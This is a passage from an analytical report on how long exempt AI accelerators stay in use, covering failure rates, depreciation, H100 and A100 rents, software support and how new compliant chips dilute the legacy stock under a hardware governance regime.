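At Delta's rates, AI chips would disappear about as slowly as guns. But Delta's figures leave out the initial testing period, when errors were about ten times as frequent and technicians replaced faulty hardware, and the records end before any wear-out phase. After testing, Cui and colleagues found no clear trend in the A100s' error rate, which fits the flat middle part of the bathtub curve.

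Such a period can be misleading. Oak Ridge had replaced about half of Titan's 18,688 GPUs by the middle of 2017, although the failure rate in the machine's first two years implied losing only a few hundred over its life. That early rate was one failure a week, or 0.3 per cent of the GPUs a year, which is close to the replacement rate for Delta's A100s.

A short study would miss even rapid wear-out. Suppose chips last six years on average and their survival follows a Weibull curve with α = 4, so that the risk of failure rises steeply with age. Among 608 new chips, the expected number of failures in the first 146 days is less than 0.01. About half the chips would fail within six years, and only 12 per cent would still work after eight. The two replacements among Delta's H100s are therefore compatible with both a stock that lasts decades and one that is mostly gone within eight years.

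Newer systems could also age differently. Shilov notes that modern data-centre GPUs consume 700 watts or more, which puts more stress on the silicon. If the link between power swings and memory errors on Summit also holds for newer chips, training runs in which thousands of GPUs start and stop work together could cause more of these errors. Chips with more memory also have more places for errors to occur, though manufacturers could offset this by providing more spare rows.

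Many newer systems, however, use liquid cooling, which should reduce failures, since heat was the main cause of failure on Titan. Combining several chips in one module leaves fewer connectors that can come loose, but a single fault may then force the owner to replace the whole module. An old stock of such modules could therefore shrink faster than one would expect from the failure rate of individual chips, especially once the manufacturer stops making spares.

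## How fast AI accelerators lose economic value

If AI chips fail as rarely as Delta's records suggest, most will still work when their owners switch them off. Owners will decide when to do that based on the revenue a chip brings in, what it costs to run and what else they could do with the electricity. Estimates of this economic life range from two to about nine years, and rental prices rose so sharply in 2026 that some confident forecasts from the end of 2025 already look wrong.

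### When it pays to switch a chip off

An owner deciding whether to keep an old chip can ignore its purchase price, because that money is already spent and any loan that paid for the chip must be repaid whether or not it runs. The decision depends on the cash cost of running the chip: electricity, cooling, repairs, staff and space. An owner with spare power and space gains by running the chip for as long as it earns more than that cost.

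In a full data centre, the chip also takes up power that a newer one could use. The owner should then keep it only while

r > c + (p / p′) × (r′ − k′)

where r is the old chip's hourly rent, c its cash cost and p its power consumption. For the newer chip, r′ is the rent, p′ the power consumption and k′ the full hourly cost, including the purchase price spread over its life. The purchase price counts here because the owner can still decide not to buy. The last part of the formula is the profit that newer chips would make from the same electricity.

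Nvidia rates a server with eight of its H100 chips, which date from 2022, at up to 10.2 kilowatts, so 1.4 kilowatts per chip is a fair allowance once networking is included. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells GPU price data and helps arrange rentals, equates a 50-megawatt cluster with about 24,000 of Nvidia's much newer GB300s, or 2.1 kilowatts each. Electricity for an H100, including cooling, costs about 15 cents an hour at 9 cents per kilowatt-hour. Suppose staff, repairs and the building bring the cash cost to 50 cents an hour.

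The full cost of a GB300 is harder to find, but a guarantee from Nvidia gives a rough idea. Nishball, Cheang and Fong (2026), in *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity*, report that Nvidia promises some chip-rental companies that it will rent their capacity at preset prices for six years if nobody else will. In the paper's low-end example, the guaranteed price averages $2.36 an hour, and a company relying on it would earn a return of about zero, so $2.36 is a reasonable estimate of the hourly cost of owning and running a GB300. Nishball, Cheang and Fong put the market rent at about $4.00 an hour on a six-year contract and $6.75 on a one-year contract.

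| Situation | Profit the H100's power would earn with GB300s | Lowest rent at which to keep the H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Power to spare | – | $0.50 |
| Power short, GB300 rents for $2.36 | $0.00 | $0.50 |
| Power short, GB300 rents for $4.00 | $1.10 | $1.60 |
| Power short, GB300 rents for $6.75 | $2.95 | $3.45 |

In April 2026 most H100s on one-year contracts rented for between $2.10 and $2.70, so an owner should have kept them in every case but the last. The $4.00 row is probably the best guide for an owner with little power to spare, because the owner has to recover the price of a new chip over several years and few people expect rents to stay at $6.75. If one-year rents were $6.75 in the first year and averaged $4.00 over all six, they would average only $3.45 over the last five.

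The calculation also assumes that the existing hall can house the newer chips. GB300 racks need liquid cooling and far more power than older halls can deliver to each rack. Until the owner rebuilds such a hall, the H100s in it don't compete with GB300s, and the 50-cent threshold applies.

A chip that fails the test may still have a long life, because its owner can sell it to someone with cheap electricity and an empty building, whose threshold is lower. Like the theft of a gun, the sale changes who holds the chip but does not shrink the legacy stock a regulator faces.

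### The lives that companies put in their accounts

In 2025, five of the largest owners of AI chips depreciated their servers over periods of five to six years. Each had either used a shorter period a few years earlier or was too new to have much of a record.

| Company | Book life in 2025 | Changes since 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 5 to 6 years | From 3 to 4 years in 2020, 5 in 2022 and 6 in 2024, then back to 5 for some equipment in 2025 |
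| Meta | 5.5 years | From 4 to 5 years by 2024, then 5.5 in 2025 |
| Alphabet | 6 years | From 3 to 4 years in 2021, then 6 in 2023 |
| Microsoft | Up to 6 years | From 3 to 4 years in 2020, then 6 in 2022 |
| CoreWeave | 6 years | 6 years since 2023 |

At the start of 2025, Amazon and Meta changed the periods over which they depreciate servers, in opposite directions. Amazon cut the useful life of some of its servers and networking equipment from six years to five, saying that technology was developing faster, particularly in AI. Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes* puts the effect at $1.4 billion of extra depreciation that year. Amazon also retired some equipment early, which cost it $920 million in the last quarter of 2024, according to the accounting newsletter Deep Quarry. Meta lengthened the useful life of its servers and expected to record about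 $2.9 billion less depreciation as a result. Hudson Labs' *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years* attributes $1.00 of Meta's 2025 earnings per share to the change.

Both companies buy enormous numbers of Nvidia chips, and the chips probably don't age differently in Meta's buildings. National Law Review's *The Useful Lives of GPUs* (2025) explains that under American accounting rules, each company estimates how long it expects to use its own equipment, so two companies with similar machines can lawfully reach different estimates. Spreading the cost evenly over the years is also a convention, and a company may write off more in the early years if the equipment loses most of its value then.

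Book lives are weak evidence of when chips retire. They usually cover all servers and networking equipment, including ordinary processors that age more slowly than AI chips. They are also forecasts, and most of the AI chips in these accounts are too new to show whether the forecasts are right. Amazon cut the book life of some of its equipment to five years, but says it had retired no A100 servers a year later, when the design was more than five years old.

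### The argument over two years or six

Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against the American housing market before 2008, made the estimate of $176 billion in understated depreciation that Fortune reported. According to National Law Review, he argues that the big cloud companies write off AI hardware over four to six years, while its real economic life is closer to two or three. Spreading the same cost over more years makes early profits look better.

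Nvidia replied that its customers depreciate the chips over four to six years based on how long they actually use them. It also argued that once the leading laboratories finish training on a chip, someone buys it to run finished models, and later someone else buys it for general scientific computing.

In Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (December 2025), Mihir Kshirsagar, who directs a technology policy clinic at Princeton, accepts that chips can pass down from one kind of user to the next but doubts that the resale market can absorb enough of them. Nvidia's data-centre sales had passed $115 billion a year, while the market for older chips was far smaller and had not grown with them. New designs arrive every 12 to 18 months, so each batch of old chips has to be sold before the next one arrives. He compares this with Tesla, whose cuts to new-car prices reduced the value of used ones by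 25 to 30 per cent a year. A used H100 is also useless without power, cooling, networking and expertise. Most companies that have those already own plenty of chips, so the likely buyers are largely the same companies as the likely sellers.

He also saw the effect in rental prices, with H100s falling from more than $8 an hour to around $2.50. On one index, they rented for $2.10 in mid-December and the older A100 for $1.35. He wrote that owners were earning their operating expenses plus a small margin at those prices, and that newer chips about 25 times as efficient would soon make H100s uneconomic in any data centre short of power.

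His claim about operating expenses seems inconsistent with the cost of electricity. For power and cooling alone to cost $2.10 an hour, an H100's owner would have to pay about $1.25 per kilowatt-hour, more than ten times a typical industrial price. The margin looks small only if operating expenses include rent for an expensive building, loan interest or the cost of the chip. Interest and the chip's price do not affect whether continuing to run the chip is profitable.

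The 25-fold figure also overstates the efficiency gap for most work. SemiAnalysis gives a similar figure, 30 times as many tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes) per second, but only for the most demanding models. Part of that gain comes from better software, because the comparison is with what the H100's generation managed a year earlier. Customers pay about three times as much rent for a new chip, but they would pay close to 25 times as much if they could get 25 times as much out of it on every task.

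### What H100s rent for

AI chips have three kinds of rental price. A contract price is what a customer agrees to pay for months or years, usually after private negotiation. An on-demand price is the publicly posted rate for hourly use without commitment. An advertised price may be one that no customer pays. SemiAnalysis notes that most chips, by value, are rented under contract, and that providers often change their posted prices only after the contract market has moved.

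The history below comes from SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. The index combines market prices with survey data and gives most weight to the largest cloud providers, which charge more. The ranges exclude the cheapest and most expensive quarters.

| H100, dollars per hour | Composite index | On-demand | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | – | – | 2.70–3.40 |
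| Second half of 2023 | 6.62 | – | 2.65–3.30 |
| Last quarter of 2024 | 3.91 | 2.85–3.15 | 1.90–2.10 |
| October 2025 | 2.84 | 2.20–3.00 | 1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | 2.82 | 2.20–3.00 | 1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | 2.80 | Sold out | 2.00–2.70 |
| April 2026 | – | Sold out | 2.10–2.70 |

The fall from $8 was mainly in posted prices. Customers who signed one-year contracts in early 2023 paid around $3, so the contract price had much less room to fall. It reached a low of $1.70, the middle of the range, in October 2025 and rose to $2.35 by March 2026. The composite index did not rise over those five months, even though the contract price did.

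These series give very different values for w, the yearly loss of usefulness in the formula for total legacy service.

| H100 price | Period | Total fall | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composite index | Late 2023 to October 2025 | 57% | 34% |
| One-year contract | Early 2023 to October 2025 | 44% | 21% |
| One-year contract | Early 2023 to April 2026 | 21% | 8% |

*GATE* assumes 30 per cent, which is close to the figure in the top row, but an analyst who had used contracts and waited six months would have got 8 per cent. At a steady decline of 21 per cent a year from early 2023, the H100's rent would have fallen below the $1.60 threshold for a crowded data centre in just under three years, and below the 50-cent cash cost in nearly eight. This partly explains the dispute, because Burry's two to three years is a plausible estimate of when an owner would want to use a chip's power supply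 for something better, but much too short for when nobody could run the chip at a profit.

No single series tracks the one-year contract price past April, but other measures show rents holding up through late November 2026. In late May, two competing indexes both stood near $2.64, according to an unofficial guide, *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index*. One of them, from Ornn, a trading platform for computing power, had just jumped to about $3.20 and dropped back, while the other barely moved. Ornn's price was $3.28 on 7 September, up from $2.69 a month before, according to a Korean news report, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026). In mid-October, an index of completed rentals stood at $2.74, while the median advertised on-demand rate was $3.53. The two are not directly comparable because they cover different providers and days, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge,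 With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The latest figure, from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), is $2.95 on 28 November.

At these prices, a four-year-old chip rents for several times its cash cost. None of them is a one-year contract price, so together they don't show that rents went from $1.70 to $2.95.

### What used chips sell for

Resale prices look much worse for owners. Standard Mobile Company's *The Rise of Refurbished GPUs* (2026) reports that A100s that cost $10,000 to $15,000 new in 2023 sold for $2,800 to $4,500 in April 2026, a fall of about 70 per cent. The company deals in used hardware, so it may want buyers to think that prices are low and supply is plentiful. National Law Review, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that H100s sell for less than half the price of new ones by their third year.

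These resale prices are strangely low next to the rents. An A100 bought for $3,650 and rented out continuously at $1.35 an hour would bring in its purchase price in under four months. Kshirsagar's point about infrastructure explains part of the gap. The renter gets a working machine in a staffed building with a fast network, while the buyer gets only a card or a server and has to find the rest. The resale and rental prices also come from different markets and months. Still, the gap is another sign that resale prices are a poor guide to usefulness.

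The market for used chips also seems larger than Kshirsagar expected. In July 2026 the trading company Compute Exchange opened a marketplace for used H100s and A100s. *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports the company's claim that buyers had asked for anything from hundreds to tens of thousands of chips. These requests may not lead to sales, and the company has an incentive to publicize them. Still, a buyer who can take ten thousand used GPUs must have somewhere to run them.

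### A contract for A100s into 2029

The A100 is the better test of a long life, because Nvidia launched it in May 2020 and has since released several generations of replacements. In August 2026 Mike Intrator, chief executive of the chip-rental company CoreWeave, told investors that it had signed a contract for A100s that runs into 2029, nine years after the design was launched. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* describes this as nine years after deployment, but Nvidia went on selling A100s for several years, so the ones in the contract may be much younger.

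Even so, a customer has agreed to pay for a chip design that will be three times as old as the lifespan Burry considers realistic. Intrator had earlier said that when a contract for some H100s ended, CoreWeave immediately rented them out again at 95 per cent of the original price. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that six-year-old A100s were still running at full utilisation. Both executives have an interest in supporting their companies' share prices, and one contract cannot show how the average A100 will be used in 2029.

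Broader data also suggest that demand for A100s is holding up. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, published in September 2026, tracked A100s that providers offer on demand. Between March and September, the share rented out rose from 74 to 90 per cent and the number on offer grew by 13 per cent, so customers were renting about 37 per cent more of them. The price also rose by 20 per cent. If A100s were becoming obsolete, one would expect at least one of these figures to have fallen.

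Ornn also estimates what each type of chip should cost per hour on contracts of different lengths. It puts the hourly price on a five-year contract at 80 per cent of the one-month price for the A100, 60 per cent for the H100 and 54 per cent for the newer B200. Nobody has to trade at these prices, but the pattern is reasonable, because a scarce new chip commands a premium that will shrink as production catches up with demand, and the A100 lost its premium years ago.

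Low rents help keep old chips busy. Ornn calculates that, on one efficient open model, a fully used A100 produces a million tokens for 12 cents of rent, compared with 27 cents for an H100 and 15 cents for a B200. The A100 is slower, but its rent is low enough to make each token cheaper. The size of this advantage is uncertain because the measurements came from different test setups. On an older model of a different type, the A100 costs slightly more than the H100, at 28 cents compared with 26. An owner can keep cutting the rent until it reaches the cash cost.

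### How much of the recovery is scarcity

The one-year rental price of an H100 rose 38 per cent between October 2025 and March 2026, to about $2.35. If the earlier decline had continued, the March price would have been about $1.55. The 80-cent difference, a third of what customers paid, came from demand growing faster than the supply of new chips. The H100 itself did not improve enough over those months to explain the rise.

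SemiAnalysis traces this to several things that happened at once. Companies began using AI agents that work for hours and use far more computation than a chat. Open models and image and video generators became popular. Memory prices multiplied and server makers raised prices by even more, so some operators delayed or dropped new clusters. The AI laboratories would normally have moved on to newer chips, but they renewed the leases on their old ones, which kept those chips off the market. By the spring, customers had booked all the new capacity due before August or September.

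Demand may last, but the shortage probably won't continue in its present form. SemiAnalysis suggests watching how fast GB300 clusters come into service, whether the shortage of chips and memory gets worse, and whether the AI laboratories' revenue keeps growing. When it wrote, it expected rents to keep rising. Prices for long contracts suggest a less optimistic outlook, since a customer who rents a GB300 for six years pays 40 per cent less per hour than one who rents it for a single year.

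How fast old chips lose value also depends on which resource is scarce. Nishball and colleagues write that the main obstacle was data-centre space in 2025, chips in early 2026 and finance by the middle of the year. A shortage of chips helps old ones keep their value, because an owner who unplugs an H100 cannot replace it, whereas a shortage of power makes them lose value faster. In November Global Data Center Hub's *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (2026) still described power as the bottleneck, so chips and power may now both be scarce.

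Rents in late November show how exposed the H100 is to replacement by newer chips. It rented for $2.95 an hour, while the B200 rented for $9.52 and the B300 for $10.85. If a B300 costs about as much and uses about as much power as the GB300 in the earlier calculation, an owner short of power should keep an H100 only if it earns more than $6.20 an hour, which is over twice its actual rent. Owners keep their H100s anyway, presumably because they cannot get enough new chips or do not believe that such high rents will last long enough to pay for new ones.

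So H100s could leave the best data centres quickly even if their own rents never fell. This would happen if Nvidia delivered more chips while electricity stayed short. Many of the H100s would then move to places with spare power, and a regulator who had counted them in a few large buildings would have to find them again. A collapse in demand would instead lower the rents of new and old chips together, and owners would switch off the old ones only when rents no longer covered their cash costs. Assuming cash costs of 50 cents, the November rent would have to fall by 83 per cent before that happened.

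### When software support ends

A chip can also lose its usefulness when its maker stops writing software for it. Programs for Nvidia's chips depend on CUDA, the company's programming platform, and each new version of CUDA supports only the designs Nvidia still wants to maintain. Cloud companies also withdraw old chips, usually with at least a year's notice. The table gives the dates for three of the A100's predecessors, with the age of each design at the time in brackets.

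| Chip | Launch | First CUDA version without it | Withdrawal from Microsoft's cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| K80 | November 2014 | December 2022 (8 years) | September 2023 (9 years) |
| P100 | April 2016 | August 2025 (9 years) | September 2023 (7 years) |
| V100 | May 2017 | August 2025 (8 years) | September 2025 (8 years) |

The last column covers withdrawals from Microsoft's standard ranges of rented machines with each chip. The ages are all longer than the book lives and about three times Burry's estimate. They are counted from each design's launch, so the last chips Nvidia sold were younger when support ended. If the A100 follows the same pattern, Nvidia will drop it from new versions of CUDA in 2028 or 2029, around the time CoreWeave's contract ends. Nvidia may well wait longer, because far more A100s are in use than there ever were K80s.

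An accelerator can still be used after Nvidia ends software support for it, because old versions of CUDA and the programs written for them keep working. The owner loses new features and, eventually, security fixes, and has to do more work to run the latest models. A business with customers to satisfy will often stop using the chips at that point, but someone with a few hundred V100s and a good programmer could keep running them.

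A regulator could ask Nvidia to end support early for exempt chips. The chips would still work, whereas a missed update in the sealed device that Petrie and colleagues propose would stop a chip working. Ending support would push law-abiding companies towards compliant chips, but it would also lower the price of the old ones for anyone willing to run them on outdated software.

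## How new production shrinks the legacy share

An exempt chip can lose importance while it still rents at full price, because buyers keep installing new chips. Nvidia sold about 700,000 A100s in 2022. In Epoch AI's records, they made up 78 per cent of the AI computing capacity sold that year, although the records for 2022 include few chips from other makers. Even if every A100 sold in 2022 still worked at the end of 2025, together they would have made up about 1 per cent of all the capacity sold since the start of 2022.

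### Yearly production compared with the existing stock

New production dilutes the legacy stock of AI chips far faster than that of any other controlled item. The table shows how much each existing stock's share of the total would shrink if production continued at the listed rate. It measures AI chips in H100-equivalents, a unit equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100. One Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents because it can do about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100.

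| Item | Existing stock | New items per year | New items as a share of stock | Legacy share after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium, if a treaty banned production | 570 tonnes | None | 0% | 100% |
| Guns in the United States, 2015 to 2019 | About 295 million | About 18 million | 6% | 83% |
| Household refrigerators worldwide | 1.5 billion | At least 75 million | At least 5% | 86% or less |
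| AI chips, 2025 | 6.7 million H100-equivalents | 13.3 million | 200% | 4% |

The gun figures add the increase between the 2015 and 2019 national surveys to the number of new guns needed to replace losses of 1 per cent a year. They are rough, given the surveys' margins of error. The refrigerator figure is a minimum because it includes only enough production to replace the units scrapped each year.

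Plutonium has no compliant version that could reduce the legacy share. If governments allowed civilian plants to keep separating plutonium, the share of old material would fall, but the new material could also go into bombs. New compliant guns and refrigerators can reduce the legacy share, but this does little good because each old item can do as much harm as before. For AI chips, reducing the legacy share helps only if the aim is to oversee most of the world's computing power or the largest training runs.

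### Growth of additions and growth of the stock

The growth rate of additions is easy to confuse with the growth rate of the stock. Additions are the capacity that chipmakers sell in a given period, and the stock is all the capacity they have sold so far. If annual additions stay constant, the stock still grows, but by a smaller percentage each year. If additions multiply by 2.5 every year, the stock's growth gradually approaches 2.5-fold per year too.

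Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* (January 2026) put the world's stock of AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) later estimated that it had reached about 20 million by the end of 2025. The stock tripled during 2025, so chipmakers must have sold about two-thirds of it that year. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026) found that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. They saw signs of a further slowdown, but these were not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

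If additions rose 2.5-fold in 2026, from 13.3 million, chipmakers would sell roughly 33 million H100-equivalents that year, and the stock would reach about 53 million by the end of December, 2.7 times the total a year earlier. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, reports a similar 2.6-fold growth in computing capacity. Older estimates of 3.3-fold or 3.4-fold growth include the surge of 2023, so 2.5 is safer for projections.

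Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts all chips sold, including those since retired or not yet installed. Retirements make little difference to the totals, because the last two years' shipments would be a large majority of the stock even if chips lasted for ever. The delay between sale and installation matters more. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. A rule that exempted only chips already in operation would therefore have exempted 20 to 40 per cent less capacity than one that exempted every chip already sold.

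How fast new production dilutes the old stock also depends on whether one counts chips, computing capacity or the capacity to run AI agents. Broadcom, which makes Google's TPUs, shipped about 65 per cent more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but their combined computing capacity doubled, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The old chips' share of the number of chips therefore falls more slowly than their share of computing capacity, which matters to an inspector who has to visit each chip. Li found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, because newer chips have better memory and faster links. At that rate, an exempt stock would provide 22 per cent of agent capacity after one year, compared with 38 per cent of raw computing capacity.

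### The legacy share after three years

Suppose that exempt chips fail at 1 per cent a year and that total capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, with every new chip complying. After three years, 97 per cent of the old chips still work, but the total is 15.6 times as large. The legacy share is

0.99³ / 2.5³ = 0.970 / 15.6 = 6.2%

If total capacity stays constant and compliant chips only replace chips that fail, the legacy share after three years is 97 per cent. The next table shows cases in between, and what happens if chips fail ten times as often.

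| Yearly growth in total capacity | Legacy share after three years, 1% yearly losses | Legacy share after three years, 10% yearly losses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 73% |
| 1.5-fold | 29% | 22% |
| 2-fold | 12% | 9% |
| 2.5-fold | 6% | 5% |
| 3-fold | 4% | 3% |

A regulator who relies on dilution therefore needs a good forecast of chip production much more than good data on failures.

A government could accidentally stop growth, as in the "None" row, if it banned non-compliant chips before factories could make compliant ones. The pause would last until the new designs were ready. Governments might also stop growth on purpose, since those worried enough about AI to require special hardware may also want to limit how much computing power companies build. A treaty that capped the world's total computing power would make the exemption for old chips last about as long as the chips themselves.

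### If growth slows

Past growth required large increases in spending. Epoch AI expects global investment in AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 per cent of world output. The largest cloud companies have been raising their investment by about 70 per cent a year, while a dollar buys about 30 per cent more computing power each year. At these rates, the amount of computing power added each year would grow about 2.2-fold annually. Epoch AI thinks that spending may not keep growing this fast after 2026, and that it could more than double each year only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

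Electricity is another obstacle. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* estimates that leading chips become about 40 per cent more energy-efficient each year. If computing capacity grew 2.5-fold a year, power consumption would still grow about 1.8-fold a year, or tenfold in four years. In late 2025, AI data centres already had about as much power capacity as New York State uses at its peak.

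The next table assumes a control date at the end of 2026, a legacy stock of 53 million H100-equivalents, and no chip failures. In the middle column, spending stays at its 2026 level, and additions grow only because each dollar buys 30 per cent more capacity.

| Legacy share at the end of | Additions grow 2.5-fold a year | Spending stays level | Additions stay level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 39% | 55% | 62% |
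| 2028 | 15% | 35% | 44% |
| 2029 | 6% | 24% | 35% |

If growth continues, compliant chips would make up about 85 per cent of capacity after two years and 99 per cent after five. If spending levels off, those shares would be 65 and 88 per cent. An estimate that secure chips could fill most of the stock within two to five years is therefore reasonable in either case, but its lower end depends on growth continuing. If the capacity added each year stopped growing, the legacy share would take about 25 years to fall to 6 per cent, by which time many of the old chips would surely have worn out.

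### What two years of delay costs

The legacy stock keeps growing until the control date. If it grows 2.5-fold a year, a two-year delay makes it 6.25 times as large (2.5²). If governments moved the control date from the end of 2026 to the end of 2028, the stock would rise from about 53 million H100-equivalents to more than 330 million.

With the earlier control date, the legacy share falls to 6 per cent by the end of 2029. With the later one, it is still 40 per cent at that point and reaches 6 per cent at the end of 2031. The delay therefore sets the legacy share back by only two years, but the extra chips last longer. If 1 per cent of chips failed each year, failures would take about 180 years to reduce the larger legacy stock to the size of the smaller one. At 20 per cent a year, they would take eight years. Wear-out would probably make the 180-year period much shorter, but failures would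 still not undo the delay quickly.

O'Gara and colleagues argue that research on security mechanisms cannot wait until a danger appears, because hardware changes take so long to reach commercial production. They want researchers to develop tools that governments can later choose whether to use. This would shorten the delay between a decision and a control date, but research alone would not slow the growth of the legacy stock. Manufacturers could build the mechanism into chips and leave it switched off. That would preserve governments' choice but make every chip somewhat more expensive.

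Haste also has drawbacks. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of the series on sealed, tamper-proof chips, expect an international body to begin with a "better-than-nothing interim standard" that uses existing technology. They think a slower, more open design process would produce much more secure chips, and that rival countries may accept only a new design they have developed together.

If the interim standard takes effect now and the stronger one in two years, about 16 per cent of capacity would meet neither standard when the stronger one begins, and 84 per cent would meet only the interim one. The interim chips would then become legacy stock, as HCFC equipment did when governments tightened the rules on refrigerants. The regulator would still be better off than with no interim standard, provided the interim mechanism does something useful, such as reporting where the chips are.

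### Census, registry and retrofit

A government that knows where the exempt chips are can act before new production dilutes them. Besides the initial census, Aarne and Petrie propose a lasting registry of chip factories, AI-relevant chips and data centres. Owners would register chips that lack the mechanism, and inspectors would look for secret factories and for stockpiles in unregistered buildings. This makes sense because someone could legally buy exempt chips over several years, assemble them into a large cluster and train a forbidden model.

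Concentrated ownership makes a first count easier. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. A census of those five companies would be quick but would leave out far too much, because the other 29 per cent was about 5.8 million H100-equivalents, more than three times what OpenAI used at the time.

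Even very high coverage could miss many chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000. Their owners would have good reason not to register them. The median is only 3 per cent of the world's stock, but it is more than the roughly 400,000 that OpenAI had at the end of 2024. Aarne and Petrie accept that small amounts of computing power would escape the system, but argue that the system could still govern the most powerful models. That argument holds only if the missing chips are scattered among many owners, which a coverage percentage doesn't measure.

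A registry would also have to record who uses the chips. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which contains about 300,000 H100-equivalents. A list of owners would still show those chips under xAI, although Anthropic decides how to use them.

Dilution works fully only if all new chips comply, so Aarne and Petrie would also have inspectors test a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. Inspectors would then have a 63 per cent chance of testing at least one chip from a batch of 1,000 tampered ones, but only about a 10 per cent chance for a batch of 100. Sampling could therefore prevent cheating large enough to noticeably change the world's legacy share. However, it could not prevent the theft of a model, for which Aarne and Petrie think one compromised device might be enough, or detect chips from a secret factory.

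Retrofits, such as the replacement network card that Petrie and Aarne consider, would reduce the absolute number of uncontrolled chips, which growth in production cannot do. Retrofitting half the exempt chips would also lower the legacy share as much as nine months of growth at 2.5-fold a year. But the owners most likely to accept a retrofit are those with the least to hide, so a programme that reached 90 per cent of chips could still miss most of the ones that worried the regulator.

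### Stocks that new production does not dilute

The worldwide legacy share can fall steeply while some countries and companies keep using only old chips. According to Bogaart and colleagues, about 10 per cent of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 has ended up in China, which would be some 2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If China received no new chips while the world's capacity grew 2.5-fold a year, its share of that capacity would fall to 0.6 per cent in three years. All of its chips would still be exempt, and together they would provide more computing power than OpenAI used at the end of 2025.

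China also makes its own AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. If Huawei ignored an international rule, its chips would barely affect the world's non-compliant share, but they could make up nearly all of the growth within China. Suppose a country outside the rule starts with 10 per cent of the world's capacity, and each year its capacity doubles while the world's grows 2.5-fold. After three years, its share would fall to about 5 per cent, but it would have eight times as much uncontrolled computing power.

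The legacy share also differs between owners. OpenAI's computing capacity grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. If that growth continued after the control date, its exempt chips would make up less than 2 per cent of its capacity within three years. A university that bought a cluster before the control date and could not afford another would still have a legacy share of 100 per cent. The gap could widen as the leading companies pass their old chips on to smaller ones. The world's legacy share does not show how many exempt chips any one owner has, so a regulator who wants to know what that owner can do with them has to count them.

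## How restrictions on new items keep old ones in use

A rule about new items can lengthen the lives of old ones. If a pollution standard makes new cars more expensive, some buyers choose used cars instead, and the price of used cars rises. More repairs are then worth paying for, so owners keep old cars on the road longer. The same can happen if a rule makes new items scarcer or less useful. The lifespan of a legacy stock therefore depends partly on the rule, and a regulator who relies on the attrition rate from before the control date may expect the stock to disappear sooner than it will.

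### When an owner scraps a car

Economists call this the Gruenspecht effect, after Howard Gruenspecht, who studied American emission standards for cars in 1982. Stavins (2005), in *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation*, an early version of a review that he published in 2006, sets out the condition behind the argument. An owner scraps a broken car if

P − V < R

where P is the price the car would fetch once repaired, V is what a scrapyard would pay for it now, and R is the cost of the repair. Suppose a 15-year-old car needs a repair costing $2,400, and a new emission standard then pushes up the price of used cars by $200.

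| | Before the standard | After the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Price once repaired (P) | $2,700 | $2,900 |
| Scrap value (V) | $400 | $400 |
| Gain from repairing (P − V) | $2,300 | $2,500 |
| Cost of repair (R) | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Owner's decision | Scrap | Repair |

The standard does not apply to this old car, but it keeps it from being scrapped. If the car pollutes much more than a new one, the standard can increase pollution for a while.

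The size of the effect depends on how many owners are close to the point where a repair is worthwhile. In *Vehicle Scrappage and Gasoline Policy*, Jacobsen and van Benthem used American registrations and used-car prices from 1999 to 2009 to estimate that when a used car's value rises by 1 per cent, the share of such cars scrapped each year falls by about 0.7 per cent of its previous level. The 15-year-old cars in their data were worth $2,668 on average, and 10.3 per cent of them left the fleet in a year. The $200 price rise in the example would reduce that rate to about 9.8 per cent, so five more cars in every thousand would survive the year.

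### How large the effect is for cars

Gruenspecht applied his argument to the stricter limits on carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides that took effect in 1981. According to Stavins, Gruenspecht estimated that the limits reduced new-car sales by 2 to 5 per cent over the first five years. As a result, total carbon monoxide emissions over the first four years were about 1 per cent higher than they would have been without the limits, and hydrocarbon emissions were up to 2 per cent higher. Nitrogen oxide emissions fell from the start. By 1990, carbon monoxide emissions were 4.5 per cent below the level expected without the limits, and hydrocarbon emissions were 15 per cent below it.

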